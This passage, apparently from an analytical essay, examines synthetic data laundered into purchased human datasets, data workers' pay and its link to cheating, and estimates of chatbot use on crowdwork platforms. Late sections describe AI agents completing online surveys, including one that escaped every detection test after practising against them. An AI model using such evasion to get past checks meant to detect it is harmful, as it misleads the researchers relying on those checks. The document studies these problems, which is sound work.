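They also proved the result for a simple linear model. When new data replaces old, each round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the expected error is n times that of the first. When data accumulates, the fresh noise in round i makes up only 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value. After ten rounds, it is 1.55 times the starting value with accumulation and 10 times with replacement. But according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation can fail when a developer first uses the data to select variables and drops some that matter.

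Neither experiment looks much like a purchased dataset with a hidden synthetic fraction. Both follow several generations of models, whereas the buyer trains once on a fixed mixture without knowing which items are synthetic. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed a mixture of this kind. In their simplest linear model, with plenty of data, the error is roughly

σ²d/n + p²c²

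Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, σ² is the noise in the labels, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from real ones. Buying more data shrinks the first term but not the second. If σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100, a synthetic share of 10% adds 0.01 to the error. The first term falls to 0.01 at 10,000 examples, and buying many more than that achieves little. A share of 1% adds only 0.0001, a level the first term reaches at a million examples.

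Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a share of synthetic data that can cause collapse, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their work with a figure of 0.1%. Neither number is a threshold, because any fixed share eventually stops the error from falling, but the harm from a small share is so slight that a developer might never notice it.

The formula also partly supports the usefulness view. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data as synthetic if it differs systematically from real data, so careless human work would do the same harm, and model output that matched real data perfectly would do none. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dohmatob and colleagues' language experiment also started from model-written stories. Those experiments therefore measured how far models drifted from an original dataset that people had not written.

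Kang and colleagues tested single-round mixtures on a much larger scale, training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters with synthetic shares from 0.5% to 100%. The best share was about 30% for web text that a model had rephrased. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Textbook-style text, which a model wrote from scratch, often made the results worse. This is good evidence that adding synthetic data doesn't always do harm. But the comparison was with unfiltered web pages, and a model's rewriting can improve many of those much more than it could improve a lawyer's worked example.

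The closest experiment to a partly laundered purchase is in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024). The researchers gradually replaced human training examples with synthetic ones, keeping the total fixed, for tasks such as fact-checking and question answering. On every dataset, purely synthetic data gave worse results than the same amount of human data. But models trained on 5,000 examples did reliably better when just 125 of them were human. A buyer might therefore benefit somewhat from the human-made part of a batch even if most of the batch is laundered.

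Filtering can also help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data beat unverified synthetic data and, in some settings, even the full human dataset. A correctness check works just as well when nobody knows who wrote the answer. But filters that keep only items similar to a small set of trusted examples can backfire. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found that they discard rare but valid cases, which speeds up the loss of variety.

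The experiments suggest that the effect of a hidden synthetic fraction on a model depends on how large the fraction is, how good the synthetic data is and what it replaces. They don't show that such a fraction will ruin a model.

### What the buyer loses when origin is hidden

If buyers didn't care about origin, sellers would have no reason to lie about it. Suppose a developer needs 5,000 examples and knows that only 125 of them need to be human. At the invented costs used earlier, $30 for a human item and $1 for a model's, it could buy the 125 and generate the rest itself for a total of $8,625. If it orders 5,000 human examples and receives the same mixture, it pays at least $150,000. The model turns out equally well, but the developer has wasted more than $140,000.

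A developer that buys laundered data also loses control over how the data is made. Kang and colleagues found that text rephrased by a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text rephrased by one with 3 billion. A model with 70 billion brought no further gain and, for one style of text, gave worse results. A developer that generates its own data can test which model works best, but a buyer of laundered data gets output from whichever chatbots the workers used.

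Knowing which items are synthetic would also let the developer give them less weight. In Dohmatob and colleagues' linear model, the best weight for flawed synthetic data falls to nearly zero once there is plenty of real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough ratio of real data keeps training stable, but a developer can't maintain that ratio without knowing how much of its data is real. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) argue that existing remedies, including accumulation, generally assume such knowledge. That seems too strong for accumulation, because a developer can keep its old data without labelling it, though some of that data must be sound to begin with. In Myakala and colleagues' small test, synthetic contamination caused no loss of accuracy, so not knowing may sometimes do no harm.

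Hidden model output in preference labels defeats the purpose of dividing the work between people and AI. A developer may use a model to label the easy comparisons and pay people to label the hard ones. If those people ask a chatbot, the developer has paid human rates for AI labels on the comparisons it didn't trust AI to judge.

There is also a legal risk. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training models on Claude's output. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and said this violated its terms of service, though it called training on another model's output a widely used and generally legitimate method. The accusation concerns deliberate copying, but a developer could train on a rival's output unknowingly if a vendor's workers had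 pasted in answers from the rival's chatbot. It is less clear whether the developer would then be in breach, since the workers may be the only ones who accepted the terms, but it would have a hard time proving that it hadn't known.

The loss is most serious when developers buy data to test models. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studied grammar tests made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not. People have often checked that the pairs are sound. When a model does the checking instead, the test becomes easier for models, probably because the model rejects pairs that confuse it, which are also the most likely to confuse other models. This undermines the usefulness view on its own terms, because a developer can't measure how useful a batch of data is with a test that overstates models' ability. Using an AI judge to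 compare the trained models may not help, since models tend to favour their own output.

People can also reveal mistakes in the buyer's instructions. Hartmann's rules classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but also said that statements about all members of a group were generic. Many annotators chose "generic" for these words, which was marked wrong, and their comments led Hartmann to revise the rules. Models tended to follow the rules as written. If the annotators had pasted the task into a good chatbot, their scores would have been higher and Hartmann might never have found the problem.

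### Where the view holds

The view that origin does not matter works best for data that a developer can check item by item. The developer can run a program against a set of tests or compare a calculation with a known result, and a correct solution is useful whoever wrote it. The view also works for routine labels with clear rules, such as the topic of a news story, if the developer can test them against some labels it knows people made. In both cases, the developer should pay roughly what model output costs.

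It is harder to judge whether origin matters for expert demonstrations. If the developer's own model could already have written an answer, training on it probably adds little. If a stronger rival model wrote the answer, it may be very useful, and any problem is more likely to be legal. For work that no model does well yet, such as an unusual tax case, a model's answer sold as an expert's may contain mistakes that only another expert would notice.

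The view fails for data meant to record something about people. A company that buys recordings to learn how people in Glasgow speak can't learn this from a synthetic voice, however natural it sounds. The same is true of preference labels when the developer wants to know what people like, and of tests of how a model compares with people. In red-team data, a prompt that gets past a safeguard is useful whoever wrote it, but a developer that wants to know what human attackers would try needs prompts from people.

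## The case that pay and working conditions cause the cheating

Developers who need human-made data rely on workers to do the tasks themselves, but unions and labour researchers describe an industry that gives workers many reasons not to. Vendors often pay by the task, set short time limits, leave training unpaid and cancel projects without warning. If these conditions drive the cheating, vendors could reduce it by offering better terms. Vendors tend to see the cheating as a breach of contract that calls for rules, monitoring and removing offenders.

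### What data workers report

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid when no tasks were available. About a quarter received no pay for training, and more than half received none for qualification tests. Most had a target time for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

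The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. But other investigators heard similar stories. Reporters interviewed more than 50 people for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One of them, a British man training models for Outlier, had done 36 hours of paid work and 12 of unpaid training. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, that averages $11.25, below the UK minimum wage. A US teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document and risked getting no pay for it because time was running out and one fault remained.

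Pay for red-teaming can be even less certain. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a project that gave workers two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if they failed.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed "click workers" from 30 countries for a book, calls them a "digital underclass" in Rojas's AFP report, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. Casilli told AlgorithmWatch that click-work platforms have relied on wage theft from the beginning. Milagros Miceli of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin added that workers rarely call it wage theft, because they have come to see unpaid time as a normal part of gig work.

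Better-paid work can be insecure too. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by Josh Dzieza, follows a writer called Katya who took a job at Mercor and was saving for the deposit on a flat. The project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Another contractor told Business Insider that a Mercor project had closed and been replaced by a similar one that paid $10 less an hour.

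None of this shows that badly treated workers use chatbots more. AWU-CWA and TechEquity give no figure for chatbot use and claim only generally that pressure on workers can lead to flaws and errors. The most direct evidence in their report comes from Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI for the vendor GlobalLogic. Lauzon said managers wanted as many data points as possible and told raters who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini", Google's own chatbot, rather than spend an hour on research. His account shows how a target for speed can bring model output into human ratings without any worker deciding to cheat, though this wasn't laundering if Google knew about it.

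### What a task pays by hand and with a chatbot

Suppose a task pays $15 and takes an hour by hand or ten minutes with a chatbot. A worker with plenty of tasks can earn $15 an hour honestly or $90 an hour by cheating. Other terms of the job also change this calculation.

| Terms | By hand | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| $15 a task, plenty of tasks | $15 an hour | $90 an hour |
| $15 a task, six tasks a day | $90 for six hours' work | $90 for one hour's work |
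| $15 a task, nothing after 30 minutes | $0 | $90 an hour |
| $15 an hour, true time recorded | $15 a task | $2.50 a task |
| $15 an hour, clock left running | $15 a task | $15 for ten minutes' work |

The time limit is the strongest part of the labour argument. Careful workers can't finish within 30 minutes and so earn nothing, which leaves them only the choice to rush, skip the task or use a chatbot. Vendors could remove this pressure cheaply by setting realistic limits and paying for unfinished work.

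Unpaid waiting and training reduce the hourly gain from cheating, because a chatbot can't shorten the wait. If each task comes with 20 unpaid minutes, honest work pays $11.25 an hour and cheating pays $30, a gap of under $19, compared with $75 without the unpaid time. Unpaid time may still encourage cheating by leaving people short of money or resentful.

Hourly pay removes the reward for speed only if the vendor knows how long the worker actually worked, so if unions ask for hourly pay, vendors may want more monitoring in return.

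Bonuses for quality are a weak deterrent to cheating. Suppose reviewers give a bonus to 60% of handwritten answers and 30% of chatbot answers. A worker with plenty of tasks can submit six chatbot answers in the time it takes to write one by hand, and so earns more in bonuses by cheating, whatever the size of the bonus. The bonus can work only if handwritten answers earn it more than six times as often as chatbot answers. It has a better chance if tasks are scarce. Using a chatbot then saves 50 minutes, worth $12.50 to someone who values an hour at $15, so at those bonus rates a bonus of about $42 would make writing by hand worthwhile. But if reviewers prefer the chatbot's answers, as they may, the bonus rewards cheating.

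Longer contracts give workers more to lose if they are caught cheating. When tasks are plentiful, a worker who cheats earns an extra $75 an hour across six tasks, or $12.50 a task. If the vendor catches one chatbot answer in twenty and dismisses the worker, losing the job must cost at least $250 to deter someone who cares only about money. For a worker who does 25 hours a week and could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, the job is worth an extra $75 a week. It therefore has to last more than three weeks to deter cheating, but Katya's first project lasted two days.

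Doubling the pay to $30 a task doubles the temptation to cheat, so losing the job must now cost a worker $500 to deter cheating. But the job is now worth $450 a week more than the alternative, so the prospect of losing just over a week of expected work is enough. Higher pay can therefore deter cheating even when vendors pay by the task, as long as they catch some cheats and the work lasts.

A union contract can have the same effect. In 2024, Google Help contractors at the vendor Accenture won 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay. For the median worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, six weeks' pay would be $2,610. If people dismissed for cheating lost that money, they would have a reason to stay honest even in the last week of a project.

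### Experiments on pay and honesty

The closest test of the labour argument is a laboratory experiment from Peking University, *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to a lump sum, pay for performance or a tournament, and gave some of them access to a language model. Participants used the model significantly more under performance pay and tournaments than under the lump sum. This supports the claim that pay structure affects AI use, but participants with access were free to use the model, so the experiment did not test whether they would break a rule or lie. The result also suggests that quality bonuses, which are a form of performance pay, could increase AI use.

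A small bonus doesn't always lead crowdworkers to use a chatbot. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), researchers offered workers 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $1.30 on top of a $5 fee. Accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, which the researchers took as a sign that people weren't using outside tools. The bonus was probably too small to tempt many of them.

Neither experiment raised the basic rate of pay to see whether hidden model use fell. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, didn't either, but they offered Americans on two platforms the same $1.25 for the same five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model, based on copying and pasting and on what people admitted. The rate of pay for this survey can't explain the difference, but the platforms' wider conditions or the people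 on them might. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. Better pay might attract more people like that.

Xu and Malkin also found that suspected model users weren't faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps these workers were doing something else at the same time. Either way, the $90 an hour in the example is an upper limit that many workers won't reach, and some may use a chatbot to save effort rather than time.

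Honesty also depends on whether people do a task themselves. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes experiments in which 95% of people were honest when they reported results themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could give an AI system a vague goal and let it report for them. The experiments didn't involve data work, but they suggest that people who wouldn't write a false answer themselves may let a machine produce one.

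Workers also have a financial reason to keep quiet about using AI. Across 13 studies with 4,956 participants, *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found that people consistently paid workers less if they had used AI, including when real gig workers' pay was at stake. A vendor that wants workers to admit using a chatbot would have to promise not to punish them for it.

### Rules, monitoring and removal

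Vendors can reply that nobody forces a contractor to accept a task. A contractor who cheats agrees to do the work personally, then takes the money for work they didn't do. Modest pay doesn't make everyone cheat. Xu and Malkin had no grounds to suspect 92% of the Prolific participants who took their basic survey of cheating.

Simple rules seem to help. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of crowdworkers used a model to summarise text when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one, and making models harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. But summaries from people who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords. When Xu and Malkin made a similar request on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, though with only 50 people in each group the drop could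 be due to chance.

Stricter controls can backfire, because stopping people from using a chatbot doesn't make them do the work properly. Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model. Another 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Outlier uses an on-screen timer from the software firm Hubstaff, and workers pause the timer when they go to the toilet. Katya had to accept a background check and install monitoring software before starting at Mercor, even though its chief executive has said its pay averages $95 an hour, according to Business Insider.

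Monitoring also creates records that someone can steal. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, says that intruders took data from the company in or around March 2026, in an incident reportedly linked to the open-source program LiteLLM. HR Dive reported that contractors began filing class actions in a California federal court on 1 April. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that one plaintiff alleges the breach exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people.

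By late April, Mercor faced at least seven such suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs say the stolen material included recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One suit accuses Mercor of breaking federal rules by sharing background checks with its partners, and plaintiffs also allege that it used interview recordings to train AI models. The suits are newly filed, and the allegations have not been proven in court. If the claim about screenshots is true, efforts to catch dishonest contractors also exposed honest contractors' data to theft.

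Unions and vendors are in conflict over keystroke monitoring. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and paste events because these were their best evidence of model use, but the Accenture contract bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements.

### When vendors remove honest workers

In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of workers said they had been suspended, and 88% of those had gone unpaid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified breach of guidelines and received what looked like a form letter from support. A friendly manager got the account restored, so the worker concluded that an automated system had made a mistake. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account while it still owed them $20 to $30, and never paid them.

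Outsiders can't easily tell which removals are fair. Kenyan workers say that Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed. The company told AFP that it had closed the accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Platforms often withhold their reasons so that cheats can't learn how to avoid detection. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, objected to this in the survey report, saying "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people".

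Wrongful removals also weaken deterrence. If the vendor in the $15 task example catches only one chatbot answer in a hundred, losing the job must cost a worker at least $1,250 to deter cheating. A secure job worth $3 an hour more than the alternative easily meets that threshold. But if the vendor also wrongly dismisses an honest worker once in every 500 tasks, cheating adds only 0.8 percentage points to the risk of dismissal on each task, and the necessary loss rises to about $1,560. An honest worker can then expect to last only about 500 tasks, so the job is worth only $1,500 more than the alternative. That is too little to deter cheating, even though the vendor catches as many cheats as before. Explaining removals and hearing appeals would therefore help the vendor as well as its workers.

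### Better terms or stricter enforcement

The two sides disagree mainly about whether better terms or more monitoring would reduce cheating more for the same money. The arithmetic suggests that each depends on the other, since the threat of dismissal works only if the job is worth keeping. Labour advocates could reply that good terms work even without monitoring because people who feel fairly treated are less inclined to cheat, but none of these experiments tested that.

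A vendor could test whether pay and working conditions cause cheating by randomly assigning contractors on one project to four groups. Two groups would get the usual terms, with pay by the task and no guarantee of further work. The other two would get hourly pay, paid training and a three-month contract. Within each pair, one group would only promise not to use AI, while the other would also face monitoring and dismissal if caught. The vendor should recruit everyone before assigning them, since better terms might otherwise attract different people. It should also compare the groups on the full cost of each usable human-made item. The test would need about 1,800 contractors to have a good chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 20% to 15%, and a vendor as large as Mercor could recruit that many.

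It is hard to measure cheating the same way in all four groups without the measurement itself deterring it. One option is to plant questions that people and chatbots tend to answer differently. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist, and only one of the other 153 did. Such an answer doesn't prove that a particular person used a chatbot, since some people would name a scientist themselves, but it can show whether one group uses chatbots more than another. The vendor would also need to investigate every dismissal independently, because it could make cheating almost disappear by dismissing everyone it suspected.

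## How often paid workers use language models

Published estimates of the share of paid workers who use chatbots run from about 1% to more than 80%. The estimates vary partly because use differs between platforms and tasks, and partly because one study counts everyone who has ever used a chatbot for paid work while another counts only people who used one for a particular job. The people in these studies were mostly crowdworkers earning a few dollars at a time, not contractors building financial models for a vendor.

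### Summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary in June 2023 to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic, or 15 (33%) at a 98% confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 61%.

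Keystroke logs supported the classifier's labels. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared little wording with the original abstract, and it labelled ten of those as synthetic. But Veselovsky and colleagues picked this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result shows what workers do when they are strongly tempted to use one.

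A month later, a larger team repeated the task with 161 workers on Prolific. Their paper, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated model use at 33% to 35%, depending on how the researchers turned the classifier's scores into a rate. They then split 720 other workers into nine groups to test whether asking workers not to use models, or making models harder to use, reduced model use. The table gives the classifier's estimate for each group.

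| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A ban or an obstacle alone lowered model use by only a few percentage points, while the two together cut it by almost half. Among workers who faced no obstacle, 15.8% of those whose instructions didn't mention ChatGPT said afterwards that they had used it, compared with 3.0% of those whose instructions forbade it. The classifier's estimates for the same two groups differed much less, at 27.6% and 24.0%. Each group had only about 80 people, but the ban seems to have done more to stop workers admitting they used a chatbot than to stop them using one.

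The summaries that the classifier labelled as synthetic kept more of the keywords that carried essential information than the human ones did (40% against 31%), but they were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, against 27%. The similarity result is slightly circular, since a classifier trained to spot ChatGPT's style will pick out texts that resemble each other. Xu and Malkin avoided this problem in their survey about drones by identifying suspected model users from pasting and admissions. The suspects' answers were still closer to one another in meaning, averaging 0.54 on a scale where 1 is identical, against 0.35 for everyone else. A typical suspect raised four themes in 31 words, compared with one theme in 12 words for a typical other participant, though the other participants expressed their themes in more varied ways. The two groups also wanted different things. For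 example, 30% of the other participants wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of the suspects.

### What workers and researchers report

Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on three platforms at two points in time. Workers on Mechanical Turk reported using AI much more often than those on Clickworker and Prolific, and the answers didn't change between the two surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a model to help answer open-ended questions. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that about a quarter of participants did this sometimes and fewer than 10% very often. The most common reason for using a model was needing help to express their thoughts, while people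 who never used one often said it would be cheating.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, got a lower figure in July 2026. They asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 workers saw the same statement in a list and reported only how many statements on the list were true, so nobody could tell which workers had admitted using AI. This method gave 14%, which wasn't significantly different from 11%.

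Both figures are probably too low. Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and 68% had used it for a study at least once. About 63% of the workers in the survey were weekly users, so if the 408 are typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all workers have used ChatGPT for a study. That is three or four times as many as report doing so. Some of those who didn't report it may have forgotten looking up a single question two years earlier.

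*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, 44 reported seeing model use in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. The share of crowdworkers who use models could be much lower than 44%, because a researcher who recruits 100 people has a 63% chance of getting at least one model user even if only 1% of participants use them. Of the 44 researchers who saw model use, 25 excluded at least some of the suspect answers, and six kept some without any special treatment.

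### Ordinary paid studies

Estimates are lower for tasks that are more typical of paid studies than summarising medical abstracts. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) logged the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Some of them may have got their answers from somewhere other than a chatbot.

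Xu and Malkin found a similar rate of 8% on Prolific that summer, but that was four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 19%. They expected more people to use a language model on a longer survey, but they suspected only one of the 50 participants who took a ten-minute version of doing so.

Other figures are less reliable. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot had copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", which is fairly conclusive evidence of language model use, but people also copy text for innocent reasons. At the other extreme, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that a commercial detector rated all 456 comments from a Prolific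 study as human-written. Those comments were optional, and people who volunteer a comment have little reason to have a chatbot write it.

The chat histories give the best measurement, because they show what workers asked ChatGPT. The 408 workers made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. Sehgal and colleagues matched chats to submissions by time, then used a model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. A human checker agreed with the model's classification on 88 of 100 submissions. By this measure, ChatGPT contributed to 1.0% of submissions, and the rate didn't rise over the three years.

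The histories cover only ChatGPT, and three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots more than once a month. Even if they had used those for studies as often as they used ChatGPT, the share would be only about 2%. Self-selection is a more serious concern, because a worker who had pasted hundreds of studies into a chatbot might well have declined to take part. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. Donors who refused to share those records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but they may have used it for different things.

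Of the 408 workers, 21 made 64% of the model-assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 387 averaged fewer than seven assisted submissions out of more than 1,600 each. If vendors' workers behave similarly, the amount of model output in a project could range from almost none to a great deal, depending on who joined.

These workers almost never lost pay for using ChatGPT. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. In 60 cases the chats contained instructions forbidding AI, and the researchers still paid every time. The earlier calculations assumed that a buyer catches one laundered item in twenty or one in a hundred, which looks too high for this kind of work.

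### Choices and ratings

Much human data consists of choices rather than text, and workers use chatbots for these too. In Sehgal and colleagues' records, 53% of assisted submissions had help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. These made up about one in every 190 submissions overall. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied something that was supposed to be personal, such as an attitude, an evaluation or a preference, which is the sort of judgment that preference labels record.

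A worker can also pass on a model's judgment without copying it outright. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which crowdworkers saw a model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster, and the workers' labels moved strongly towards the model's.

But workers who use a chatbot for written answers may not use it for multiple-choice questions. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that every chatbot they tried answered correctly. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of other participants. Perhaps they had a chatbot write the long answers and then clicked through the rest at random. If so, preference labels bought from these people would be noise, which may be worse than labels from a chatbot.

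### Agents that complete surveys unaided

An AI agent can now complete an online survey with no further help. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent in 2025 that produced coherent survey answers, and he called the technology a potentially existential threat to online survey research. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that completing a survey from a link is much easier than working undetected on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behaviour for months. They also complained that Westwood had withheld the agent's code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

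Some of the same researchers tried to count AI agents on real survey platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on each of the other platforms. Even the flagged respondents looked more like scripted bots than language models, because their answers were poor.

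Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't test. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But a detector that wrongly flags up to about 2.4% of surveys completed by people could plausibly pass the same trial, so a finding that agents completed 1% of surveys could consist entirely of false alarms.

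Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, worked independently of Prolific and published their tests. They tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 14% on Clickworker, 20% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure wasn't significantly higher than the in-person one. These rates are higher than Gordon and colleagues' at least partly because one test flags suspicious typing and pasting, which also catches people who paste in a chatbot's answers. Mechanical Turk's rate should matter less in future, since the platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

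One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance and practised against them, escaped detection completely. It took 22 minutes to finish a survey that took people eight, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way. But the same running cost would be well below the pay for specialist work at $90 an hour, which comes to about $33 for 22 minutes.

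The evidence of agents in experiments that measure reaction times is weaker. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, found that several of their 39 Prolific participants responded with a statistical regularity that people don't normally show. They compared the participants' responses with simulated data rather than with a real agent's, so they can't be sure that these participants used agents.

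### Why vendors' projects may differ

None of these studies measured a vendor's specialist projects, which differ from crowdwork in some ways that raise the rate and others that lower it. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and vendors' tasks are usually both. Heavy ChatGPT users were also more likely to use it for studies, and many professionals now use a chatbot at work every day. But vendors interview their contractors and often monitor them, and someone earning $90 an hour has more to lose than someone earning $1.25 for a survey. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, rates the risk highest for tasks with a lot of text and lower where someone supervises the participants or checks their identities. A vendor's project can easily involve both a lot of text and identity checks.

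Better models probably increase AI use more in expert work than in surveys. ChatGPT could already answer most survey questions in 2023, which may be why Sehgal and colleagues saw no rise in use afterwards. It couldn't have built a usable financial model for a share offering, so an investment banker had little reason to use it for that. As models improve at such work, experts have more reason to use them. Some experts already use AI for surveys, too. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' survey about chatbot use admitted using AI to fill in parts of it, though nobody had told them not to.

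The evidence supports roughly these ranges:

| Work | Model use | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary studies on Prolific | 1–3% of submissions | Heavy users may not have shared their records |
| Prolific studies with open-ended questions | 2–10% of participants | Small samples and false alarms |
| Summaries in 2023, with no ban or obstacle | 25–45% of summaries | Researchers chose a tempting task |
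| Surveys on Mechanical Turk since 2025 | 40–85% of participants | Bots and careless workers inflate the count |
| Unaided agents on other platforms | Probably under 5% of respondents | Some agents may escape detection |
| Vendors' expert projects | Unknown | None of these studies measured it |

These studies' findings are compatible with a rate of language model use of either 1% or 50% on expert projects. A developer that applies the Prolific or Mechanical Turk figure to its own data is guessing.

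### What an audit would need

A developer could estimate how often workers on a project use language models by auditing a sample of their submissions. Checking many items from each worker adds little, because a few workers do most of the cheating. Sehgal and colleagues had 712,930 submissions, but their 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 1.3% is about as precise as 4,200 unrelated submissions would give. If the true rate is around 5%, one item from each of about 1,800 contractors would be enough to estimate it to within a percentage point, before allowing for errors in detection. The auditor should make each contractor's chance of selection proportional to the number of items they deliver, so that the estimate reflects the whole dataset rather than the average contractor.

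The auditor also needs to know how often its detection method is wrong. It could pay some contractors to do the same tasks in a supervised room without a chatbot, and pay others to use one and hide it. If the method flags a share f of the first group and a share s of the second, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

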